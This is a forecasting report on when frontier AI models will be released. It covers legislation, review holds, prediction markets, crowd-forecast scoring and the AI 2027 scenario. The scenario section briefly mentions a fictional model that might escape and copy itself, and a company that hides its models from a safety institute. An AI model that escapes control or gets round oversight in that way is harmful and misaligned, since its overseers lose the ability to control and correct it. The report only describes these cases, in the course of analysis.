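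The draft was later split into 11 bills, and the safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Saxena (2026) writes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the act would require developers to report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. The package would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models, which could block the Illinois audits before they begin. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a House vote in December.

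The November elections made new federal rules more likely, but probably not a licensing system. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for proposals ranging from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability). A kill switch would make a withdrawal like Fable 5's easier but wouldn't by itself delay a release.

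Trump could veto any of these bills. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves. The accord he signed with their chief executives in September relies largely on voluntary measures such as audits.

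Bills that require disclosure have the best chance of passing, because large developers and safety advocates both support them. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a sudden order from his administration seems more likely to cause a long delay in the United States than a new licensing law. Forecasts for late 2029 are more uncertain, because they also depend on the next president and the Congress elected in November 2028.

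### Adding a review to a forecast

A review period delays a single predicted release date by at most the length of the review. The table assumes that the developer does no other preparation during the review, so every day of the review delays the public release.

| Review | Model otherwise due 15 June 2028 | Model otherwise due 20 December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 June 2028 | 20 December 2029 |
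| 14 days | 29 June 2028 | 3 January 2030 |
| 30 days | 15 July 2028 | 19 January 2030 |
| 90 days | 13 September 2028 | 20 March 2030 |

The first model still comes out in 2028 whichever review applies. Even the shortest review delays the second until 2030, so a forecast of release "by the end of 2029" would be wrong. To meet that deadline, a model would have to be ready by 17 December 2029 with a 14-day review, by 1 December with a 30-day review, or by 2 October with a 90-day review.

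A forecaster who spreads the probability over several years needs to make a much smaller correction for a review. For GPT-7, the calculation based on the two past intervals between whole-number versions gives a 57.0% chance of release by 30 June 2028 and a 73.9% chance by the end of 2029. Adding the length of a review to every possible release date lowers those chances as follows.

| Review | GPT-7 by 30 June 2028 | GPT-7 by 31 December 2029 |
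|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 73.9% |
| 14 days | 56.4% | 73.6% |
| 30 days | 55.6% | 73.3% |
| 90 days | 52.7% | 71.9% |

A review has a smaller effect on the forecast for the later deadline because the calculation assigns less probability to the months just before that deadline. For both deadlines, even a 90-day review affects the forecast much less than the choice of past releases used to make it.

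Reviews wouldn't permanently slow the arrival of new leading models, provided that developers kept working on the next model while they waited. If every developer faced the same 90-day review, each release would come 90 days later, but the gaps between releases would stay the same. A review that applied only to American developers could let a foreign competitor gain on them. The typical leading model has stayed in first place for seven weeks, so a model held for 90 days could be out of date by the time the public got it.

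### Blocks with no fixed end

A licensing rule or a court order may block a model's release without a fixed end date. A forecaster then has to estimate both the chance that a block is in force when the model is ready and the chance that it ends before the forecast's deadline.

The second can be calculated by assuming that a block has the same chance of ending on each day it remains in force. If half of all such blocks end within h days, the chance that one ends within t days is 1 − 2^(−t/h). The June 2028 model has 199 days left in 2028, and the December 2029 model has 11 days left in 2029.

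| Half of blocks end within | June 2028 model free by the end of 2028 | December 2029 model free by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days, as long as the controls on Fable 5 | more than 99% | 35% |
| Six months | 53% | 4% |
| Two years | 17% | 1% |

Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being blocked when it is ready and would otherwise certainly come out on time. If half of blocks end within six months, the June 2028 model has a 95% chance of release by the end of 2028 (90% plus 53% of 10%). The December 2029 model has about a 90% chance of release by the end of 2029, because a block that starts so close to the deadline would almost always last past it.

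Both inputs are guesses, and the 18 days come from a single case. The government and Anthropic settled that case quickly because a new filter could fix the fault officials had found. A dispute over whether a developer may use its training data, or a rule requiring proof of safety when nobody agrees on the test, could last much longer. Anthropic has warned that applying the standard used against Fable 5 to every company would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

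Most of the risk of a year without a new leading model comes from a possible industry-wide halt. Requiring every developer to get a licence could cause such a halt if regulators were slow to approve applications. A rule that applied only to American developers would add less to that risk, to the extent that developers elsewhere could release a new leading model.

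## Crowd forecasts and betting markets on release dates

Crowds of forecasters can weigh past releases, company promises, chip supply and politics together. Metaculus combines its volunteers' probabilities into one forecast. On Manifold, people bet play money. On Polymarket and Kalshi, traders use real money to buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents roughly means a 60% probability.

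These crowds have often missed release dates by months, in both directions. They expected GPT-5 and Grok 5 too early and GPT-6 too late.

### GPT-5

H559's Metaculus question on GPT-5 opened on 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out, and drew 1,229 forecasters. Their final median forecast was 14 August 2025, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August.

That small error is weak evidence of skill, because the final forecast came so late. Seven weeks before GPT-5's release, Sam Altman had promised it for the summer, so by August anyone could have guessed the date to within a few weeks. The final forecast also still gave a 25% chance to dates that had already passed without a release (its lower quartile was 30 July), probably because some forecasters had stopped updating.

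Older forecasts are a better test.

| Forecast made | Crowd | Middle date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2024 | Manifold, 354 traders | About 11 February 2025 | 177 days too early |
| Between December 2024 and March 2025 | Metaculus, 996 forecasters | 5 July 2025 | 33 days too early |
| August 2025 | Metaculus, 1,229 forecasters | 14 August 2025 | 7 days too late |

The first row comes from the Manifold market *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5*. Its traders gave a 43% chance of release before February 2025 and 62% before March. They expected to wait less than five months, but the release took ten and a half.

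The second row comes from an older copy of H559's question. The forecast's quartiles were 1 May and 30 September 2025, so GPT-5's release fell within its middle half. Altman said on 12 February that GPT-5 was "months" away, so the forecast is more impressive if the crowd made it in December, before he spoke.

Metaculus also scores a crowd's forecasts over the whole time a question is open. Spreading the probability evenly over the permitted dates scores zero, and a near-perfect forecast scores more than 100. The GPT-5 crowd scored 7.0, so for most of the two and a half years its forecasts were only slightly more useful than an even spread.

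A final median can also be badly wrong when no company announces the event in advance. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves* (2023) asked when OpenAI would beat GPT-4's factual accuracy. The question resolved on 13 May 2024, the day GPT-4o came out. The final median of its 49 forecasters was 16 November 2024, 187 days too late, and even their lower quartile was 55 days too late. Without a promised date, forecasters had to predict both a release and how well the new model would do on a test.

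### GPT-6

The Metaculus crowd forecasting GPT-6's release date was much smaller. Three copies of its forecast survive from autumn 2025, about a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026.

| Copy | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Median too late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 11 Nov 2026 | 6 May 2027 | 29 Jan 2028 | 245 days |
| October 2025 | 16 | 26 Sep 2026 | 9 Mar 2027 | 15 Dec 2027 | 187 days |
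| November 2025 | 17 | 27 Oct 2026 | 27 May 2027 | 16 Nov 2027 | 266 days |

The first and last rows appear beside H559's GPT-5 question, and the October quartiles appear beside Metaculus's *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025).

GPT-6 came out before the lower quartile in all three copies. Nearly the same people made all three forecasts, so this counts as one miss rather than three. Even a perfectly calibrated crowd would see a quarter of releases arrive before its lower quartile, so the miss alone doesn't show that the forecasters were careless.

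The crowd's median forecasts put GPT-6 between 579 and 658 days after GPT-5. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had been 877 days, so the crowd expected OpenAI to speed up, but GPT-6 arrived even sooner, after 392 days. The median forecast moved 58 days earlier between September and October, then moved later again by November.

### Real-money prices for GPT-6

Polymarket traders could bet on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by 30 September 2026. The correct answer was yes, because OpenAI released a model with that exact name to the public in early September.

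| Date in 2026 | Price of "yes" | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | About 78¢ | 138 |
| 25 April | 57¢ | 131 |
| About 12 June | 51¢ to 61¢ | About 83 |
| Second half of August | 43¢ | Fewer than 20 |

The April prices come from Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?*, which republishes Polymarket data. The June trades come from Struct, a similar site, and the August price comes from Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*.

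The price became less accurate as the release approached. It probably fell in April because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, which made another new generation within five months look less likely. By August, OpenAI had slowed work on Astra for safety reasons and had not announced when it would finish. A price of 43¢ may have been reasonable on that evidence, but it would have misled anyone who assumed that prices always become more accurate near the deadline.

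Traders in August were more certain about the other deadlines. They gave GPT-6 an 11% chance of release by the end of August and an 84% chance by the end of the year. It was released between those dates, as the odds suggested.

By 2 September, most of the doubt was about the model's name. In *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, Hari (2026) compared two Kalshi contracts with a 1 October deadline. One paid out if OpenAI released Astra and traded at 98¢ to 99¢. The other paid out if OpenAI released "a model called GPT-6 or greater" and traded at 87¢ to 89¢. Dividing the second price by the first gives about an 89% chance that OpenAI would use the number 6 or higher if it released Astra in time. OpenAI did so on 3 September.

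Many of these prices come from very little trading. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* shows a price of 21¢ on 15 August, when people had traded $10.64 in total. The best offers to buy and sell were 20¢ apart, so the 21¢ could stand for anything from about 11¢ to 31¢. In April, the gap between offers was 22¢ for the 30 September contract, when Polymarket showed a price of 57¢.

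### Kalshi's prices for Grok 5

On 3 June 2026, Kalshi traders gave Grok 5 a 14% chance of release before 1 July, 83% before 1 October and 87% before 1 January 2027. Total trading was only about $10,000, according to ClearMarket's *Will xAI release Grok 5 by December 31, 2025?* (2026).

Grok 5 was still unreleased on 10 November, IBTimes UK reported, so it missed both the July and October dates. That made the first price roughly right but the second badly wrong. Traders had seen a 69% chance of a release from July to September, even though Musk had not named a launch date since missing his first-quarter target.

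The January contract was still open in November, but its June price of 87% was out of date because most of that probability was for months that had passed. The June prices gave a 17% chance that Grok 5 would not be released before October, and a 4% chance that it would be released in the last quarter. They therefore implied only a 24% chance (4 ÷ 17) of release by the end of the year if it had not been released by the start of October. Musk's 10 November estimate of "2 or 3 months" also ends after the deadline.

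Polymarket traders were more sceptical about July than Kalshi traders. Early on 3 June, ClearMarket recorded 11% on Polymarket and 16% on Kalshi, with about 13 times as much trading on Polymarket. ClearMarket attributed Kalshi's higher price to thin trading. The lower price was closer to the outcome, though one contract isn't enough to tell which site is better.

### Scoring the June 2026 release market

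The Brier score gives a number to such errors. For each question, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the stated probability and square the result. The score is the average over all questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, but 0.25 from saying 90%.

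In Manifold's *June 2026 AI model releases* (2026), 131 traders bet on which models would reach the public that month. The table compares the three highest prices in mid-June with what each company did with its main model.

| Option | Price | Main model by 30 June | Squared error if "no" | Squared error if "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.x | 93% | GPT-5.6 open only to selected partners | 0.865 | 0.005 |
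| Any Grok model | 85% | Grok 4.5 still in private testing | 0.723 | 0.023 |
| Gemini 3.x Pro | 77% | Gemini 3.5 Pro unreleased, later shelved | 0.593 | 0.053 |
| Average | | | 0.727 | 0.027 |

If only the main models count, all three answers are "no", and the average score of 0.727 is almost three times as bad as always saying 50%. But the rules were looser, and would have accepted any Grok model for the second option and a full release of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had offered only as a preview, for the third. If GPT-5.6's release to partners counted as public and the other two answers stayed "no", the average score would fall to 0.44.

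The score also depends on which options are included, because a scorer who picks only the highest prices will find only overconfidence. Traders gave GPT-6 a 5% chance and Claude Opus 5 a 14% chance, and neither came out in June. Adding those two to the three failures also brings the score down to 0.44.

Three failures are also weaker evidence against the markets if they could have had a common cause. If the prices were right and the outcomes were independent, all three would fail only 0.24% of the time (7% × 15% × 23%). If they tended to fail together, for example because of a government order, the chance could be as high as 7%. But the known reasons were partly separate. The government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, while Grok 4.5 came out nine days after the end of the month.

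Traders on Polymarket made the same mistake with real money. In June, the market *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* was priced at 93.5¢, with $97,000 traded. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public in July. OpenAI's usual pace gave traders good reason to expect a new version, but they gave very little weight to the possibility that an official would intervene.

A forecast can also get a low Brier score when its predicted date is far off. In September 2024 the Manifold traders gave GPT-5 a 2%, 5%, 16%, 23%, 43% and 62% chance of release before the start of each of six successive months. All six answers were "no", and the average score was a seemingly good 0.11. Yet the date by which the traders' odds implied a 50% chance of release was almost six months too early. The four easiest deadlines lowered the average, and the market listed no deadline after the start of March 2025.

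### Metaculus's own record on AI

One solution is to average the Brier score over every possible deadline in a question's range. This average is called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and again lower is better. An analysis by Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus applied both scores to the site's resolved AI questions.

| Type of question | Number | Crowd's score | Simple rule's score |
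|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (Brier) | 64 | 0.207 | 0.25, always saying 50% |
| Date or quantity (CRPS) | 88 | 0.096 | 0.172, spreading probability evenly |

The crowd beat the simple rule by 17% on yes-or-no questions and by 44% on dates and quantities. Critics had called its yes-or-no forecasts close to chance. Metaculus replied that hard questions produce poor scores even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who says 30% will still score 0.21 on average. In a simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

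That is a fair defence of the crowd's calibration, but a calibrated forecast can still be too vague to use. The 0.096 figure is also less reassuring for release dates because the questions covered chips, funding, laws and research topics as well as models, and Metaculus warns that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. The even spread is also a weak baseline. A fairer test for release dates would compare the crowd's forecast with one based on the gap between a company's previous model releases.

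Metaculus also tested a second way of combining forecasts, which gives more weight to people with better records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%. It scored better than the first on yes-or-no questions (0.182) but slightly worse on dates and quantities (0.103). Mühlbacher explained in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on the questions it forecast worst, and that pushing its forecasts further made those errors larger.

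### When a rollout counts as a release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers in stages, so its release date depends on how a forecasting question is worded. Businesses using OpenAI's cybersecurity platform got it first, and Altman apologised to everyone else (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*). A day later it reached Business customers and people paying $100 or $200 a month (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). It reached the $20 plan a few days after that (Digital Trends, *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*).

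| What the question requires | When GPT-6 Astra met it |
|---|---|
| Commercial access for at least some users | 3 September 2026 |
| Public access, even if only on an expensive plan | 4 September |
| Access on the $20 plan | About 7 September |
| Access for free users | Not in the first rollout |

The first wording comes from Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6"*. On 9 May, traders gave a release before June a 9% chance. A restricted release like that of Claude Mythos Preview would have counted. The second wording comes from Kalshi's rules for Grok 5, which exclude a closed beta but accept a "high-cost subscription tier". Polymarket's GPT-6 rules also excluded private access but allowed an open waiting list.

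These differences didn't matter for a deadline at the end of September. If a similar rollout began on 30 December 2027, the release would fall in 2027 under the first two wordings but on 3 January 2028 under the third. A question that required free access might never resolve as "yes". According to Digital Trends, free users never received GPT-5.6 Sol but got a lighter model, GPT-5.6 Luna, about a month later.

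A model's name can also confuse someone who reads a market's rules strictly. The model appeared as "GPT-6 Pro" in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, according to Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*, and as "Astra" in other OpenAI products. Polymarket's rules would have accepted any name if people recognised the model as the successor to GPT-5, but Kalshi's required the name to include the number.

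The person who runs a small market may have to settle such disputes. In Manifold's June market, the creator counted Claude Fable 5 as a "Claude Mythos" release because it belonged to the same class. Another dispute was over whether Qwen 3.7, a Chinese model whose announcement was dated 31 May, counted as a June release. One trader said that the date was due to time zones and that the model had come out 16 hours after MiniMax M3, which the creator had already counted. The creator eventually counted Qwen 3.7 too. The same trader complained that the creator was also betting in the market.

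Separate crowds can also give inconsistent answers to related questions. On Metaculus, the final median forecast for the announcement of GPT-5 was 14 August 2025. The median in Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024) was two days earlier, although OpenAI was very unlikely to release the model before announcing it. The second question had 113 forecasters, about a tenth as many as the first.

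### Suspected insider bets on GPT-5.2

In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new language model by 13 December. Four of them together made more than $13,000, according to The Information. The bets added to suspicions that some people betting on Google's and OpenAI's releases have private information, perhaps because they work at those companies. More companies have since clarified that their rules against trading on confidential information cover prediction markets.

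A trader could have made the same bet after reading The Verge's report that OpenAI was aiming for 9 December, so the profits don't prove that anyone cheated.

If insiders do trade, a sudden price rise shortly before a release is better evidence than the same rise months earlier. Someone who knows the date and buys at 40¢ gains 60¢ per contract, so making $13,000 takes about 21,700 contracts. Buying that many in a thin market would push up the price and reveal part of what the buyer knows. A low price is weaker evidence, because people who know the date may follow their employer's rules and not trade.

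Inside information helps much less with forecasts for 2027 to 2029. An employee may know next week's launch date, but nobody inside a company knows how long a safety hold or government review will last in 2028. Even in August 2026, less than three weeks before GPT-6's release, OpenAI was still deciding whether its safeguards were good enough, and the market price for the release was below 50¢.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2029

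The Metaculus questions that reach into these years have few forecasters, and the copies below date from October 2025.

| First release of | Median | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A model using "neuralese recurrence" | 26 September 2027 | 46 |
| A downloadable model with 100 times GPT-4's training compute | 17 May 2028 | 11 |
| Any model with 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute | 31 May 2029 | 21 |

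They appear in the list beside the GPT-6 question by exmateriae. A model with neuralese recurrence would reason by feeding its internal numbers back into itself, without first turning them into words. The lower and upper quartiles for that question are 21 October 2026 and 27 January 2029, more than two years apart.

A reader who uses an old forecast should first remove the dates that have passed. The neuralese crowd gave a 25% chance to dates before 21 October 2026. If no such model had appeared by then, the reader would scale the remaining 75% up to 100%, and the new median would be the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance of release. If the probability is spread evenly between the old median and the upper quartile, that date is in late May 2028. This is eight months after the old median, and the shift comes only from the passage of time, not from any change in forecasters'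 views of the technology.

FutureSearch, which produces forecasts with AI, estimated in late 2026 when OpenAI would release a "step-change" model. It gave a 26% chance by the end of June 2027, 46% by the end of 2027 and 62% by the end of 2028. These figures are low because the model must lead on most major benchmarks for four weeks, and Anthropic or Google could end that lead by releasing a model they had been holding back. The chance that OpenAI releases any new frontier model in 2027 is much higher.

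The same figures imply that if OpenAI doesn't meet the test by the end of 2027, it has a 30% chance of meeting it in 2028 (16 ÷ 54). The forecast therefore reflects some doubt about whether OpenAI can regain a clear lead at all, as well as about when.

The best guide to a crowd's likely error on a named model such as GPT-7 is its record on GPT-5 and GPT-6. About 10 to 12 months before those releases, the crowds' median dates were wrong by 177 to 266 days, too early for GPT-5 and too late for GPT-6. If a crowd's median for GPT-7 were 30 June 2028, an error of up to 266 days in either direction would put the release between 8 October 2027 and 23 March 2029. With only two models as evidence, even that range could be too narrow, especially for a forecast made two years ahead.

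## Expert surveys and scenario forecasts for 2027 to 2029

Experts who write about 2027 to 2029 usually predict when AI will gain an ability, such as being able to replace a company's programmers, whereas traders who bet on GPT-6 had to predict its release. To get a release date from an expert's prediction, a forecaster also has to estimate whether the developer would release such a model, to whom, and how soon, and most surveys and scenarios don't include those estimates.

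### The releases in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, does include releases. It follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, as it builds AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the group and is the scenario's lead author. The table lists OpenBrain's models up to September 2027.

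| Model | Date in the scenario | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | By late 2025 | The public |
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | The public |
| Agent-1-mini | Late 2026 | The public |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | OpenBrain only |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | OpenBrain, and allied governments to a limited extent from August |
| Agent-3-mini | July 2027 | The public |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | OpenBrain only |

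In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2, partly because the model might be able to escape and copy itself, but also because the company wants to use it for AI research. The public waits until July for Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of a model that OpenBrain has had since March. OpenBrain doesn't tell the British government's AI safety institute about its private models either. It had agreed to share models with the institute before deployment, but it counts only external use as deployment.

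In the Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives a reason for the gap. He expects companies to release few new models while AI is rapidly improving AI, because they would rather spend the resources on speeding up AI progress further. If he is right, faster progress could mean fewer releases, and a forecaster who moved every release date earlier because abilities had arrived early would be moving some dates in the wrong direction.

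When the scenario came out, its authors expected events to move somewhat more slowly than it described. Eli Lifland, another co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028, though 2027 was his most likely single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning about a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast. This exact sequence of releases was far less likely because, as Lifland also points out, a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one.

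### Scoring the releases due by the end of 2026

OpenBrain is fictional, so scoring its releases requires a real company to compare it with. OpenAI is the obvious choice because it made 12 of the 17 models that led the Epoch Capabilities Index after GPT-4.

| Claim in the scenario | What had happened by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The leader has a public model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025 | The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about half that | Probably wrong |
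| The leader releases a better model in early 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex in February and GPT-5.4 Pro in March | Right |
| That model used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | No public estimate | Unknown |
| The leader releases a smaller, cheaper model in late 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | Right, ignoring the exact price |
| The late-2026 release puts the leader far ahead again | Claude Fable 5.2 still led a general index after GPT-6.2 came out | Wrong |

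The scenario dated two releases, and both happened in about the right season. That was not hard to predict, because the recent rate of new leading models implies an 84% chance of at least one in any three-month period. The scenario was less accurate about what the models would be and how far ahead they would put their developer.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) does not score releases separately, but it notes that they had become more frequent and that the race was closer than expected. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, whereas the project now puts the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. This difference matters for the scenario's account of 2027 because a company that is nine months ahead can keep a model private for six months and still be ahead when it releases a version of it, while a company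 with a two-month lead would probably lose customers to a rival long before then.

### Slower abilities and faster releases

To grade abilities, the authors compare each measure's actual progress with the progress in the scenario. A pace of 50% means that reality moved half as fast. Over 2025 they put the overall pace at about 65%, with large differences between measures:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
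- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario's leader reached that value.
- The length of coding task that models could complete with 80% reliability grew at either 104% or 66% of the scenario's pace. The authors had published a graph with an error in it, and the lower figure uses that graph.

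The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace, so a simple mean of all 15 gives 75%. The authors prefer to average by category, which gives computing power less weight.

Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It no longer counted the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified, or the late-2025 compute predictions, which may explain some of the rise.

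Dividing the time between April 2025 and an event in the scenario by the pace gives how long after April 2025 the event would happen at that pace. Agent-3-mini comes out 27 months after April 2025 in the scenario, so at 75% of the scenario's pace it would come out after 36 months.

| Pace | Agent-2 in internal use | Agent-3-mini on general release |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the scenario | January 2027 | July 2027 |
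| 90% | March 2027 | October 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | September 2028 |

The middle column is a reasonable use of the method, although the authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would make the dates later. The right-hand column is much weaker because it depends on releases slowing down along with abilities, and so far the opposite has happened. In 2026 OpenAI released six numbered flagship versions, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, while the leading company in the scenario releases one new model and one cheaper version that year. The comparison is a little unfair, since the authors named only the releases that mattered to their story, but it gives no reason to delay a release forecast when abilities are behind schedule.

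### Dating an automated coder

The authors now forecast with a mathematical model that does not include AI model releases. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

They date it in three ways. Their original method extends the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would be enough. Another extends the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their favourite method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If uplift is now u, an automated coder needs U, and u − 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

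months = D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

The method subtracts 1 from each uplift because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. After the subtraction, the uplift has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table counts from August 2026, roughly when the group published the method, and changes one estimate at a time.

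| Change | Wait in months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |

The largest difference comes from disagreement about the current uplift from AI. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4, which Kokotajlo thinks is probably too high. METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study but thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Changing the uplift from 4 to 1.2 moves the forecast by 20 months.

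All three methods give similar dates. This makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing. Those views also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, partly because METR had revised its set of tasks. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that summer, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

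All these dates assume that progress runs as fast as is technically feasible, a condition the group adopted in 2026. Its earlier documents implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but the authors had given the matter little thought, and some had assumed there would be no such slowdowns. The condition excludes every deliberate slowdown, including safety holds, government orders and agreements between companies. OpenAI broke the condition when it paused training for two weeks in August 2026, but the pause was too short to matter for a date in 2028.

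### Whether a developer would release it

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the twenty who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six said it would depend, for example on the company.

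The study's summary also reports that 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for themselves. This doesn't conflict with the earlier count, because a researcher could expect this and still expect some public release.

The most common argument for secrecy, made in 12 interviews, was that a released model would also speed up competitors. Participants in ten interviews raised the shortage of chips, since a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and to run its own research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If so, selling access would have to bring in a lot of money to be worthwhile.

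The main argument against expecting secrecy was also about money. A startup founder said that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do it. Participants in seven interviews mentioned government intervention, which could force a company to open up a model it wanted to keep to itself. Another participant expected a compromise in which companies keep the full model private and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it, much as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini.

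The sample is too small and unusual to supply a probability. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. Even in a random sample, four out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 6% to 44%. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public despite rating it "High" for its ability to help improve AI systems, which counts somewhat against the majority's view. OpenAI might treat a model that could replace most of its researchers differently.

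Assumptions about public release can change a forecast more than technical disagreements do. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2028 if development continues at full speed, and a 25% chance that a deliberate slowdown would push it past that date. The chance that it exists by mid-2028 is then 37.5%. If it does exist by then and there is a 20% chance that the developer releases it to the public by the end of 2028, the chance of both is 7.5%. If the chance of release is 70% instead, the chance of both is 26%. Neither figure is much use for forecasting ordinary releases, because the developer could keep selling weaker frontier models throughout.

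### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Forecasts of AI abilities have a recent track record. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
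| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score was 66.3%, but the later figure doubles the error to about 13 points.

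The revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. Some of the gap came from an outdated starting point, because the survey's $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew to about 4.8 times its starting level.

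AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This half did about as well on the survey as those who expected it later, so a good one-year benchmark forecast is little help in deciding whether to believe someone who predicts 2028 or someone who predicts 2035.

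Benchmark scores are only loosely connected to release dates. The 24% score on FrontierMath came from o3, which OpenAI presented in December 2024 and released to the public 117 days later. A forecaster who correctly predicted that score for the end of 2024 and treated it as a release would have been about four months early. A rising score means that some developer has a better model and has let somebody test it, but a forecaster still has to predict which developer it is, what the model will be called and how long the public will wait for it.

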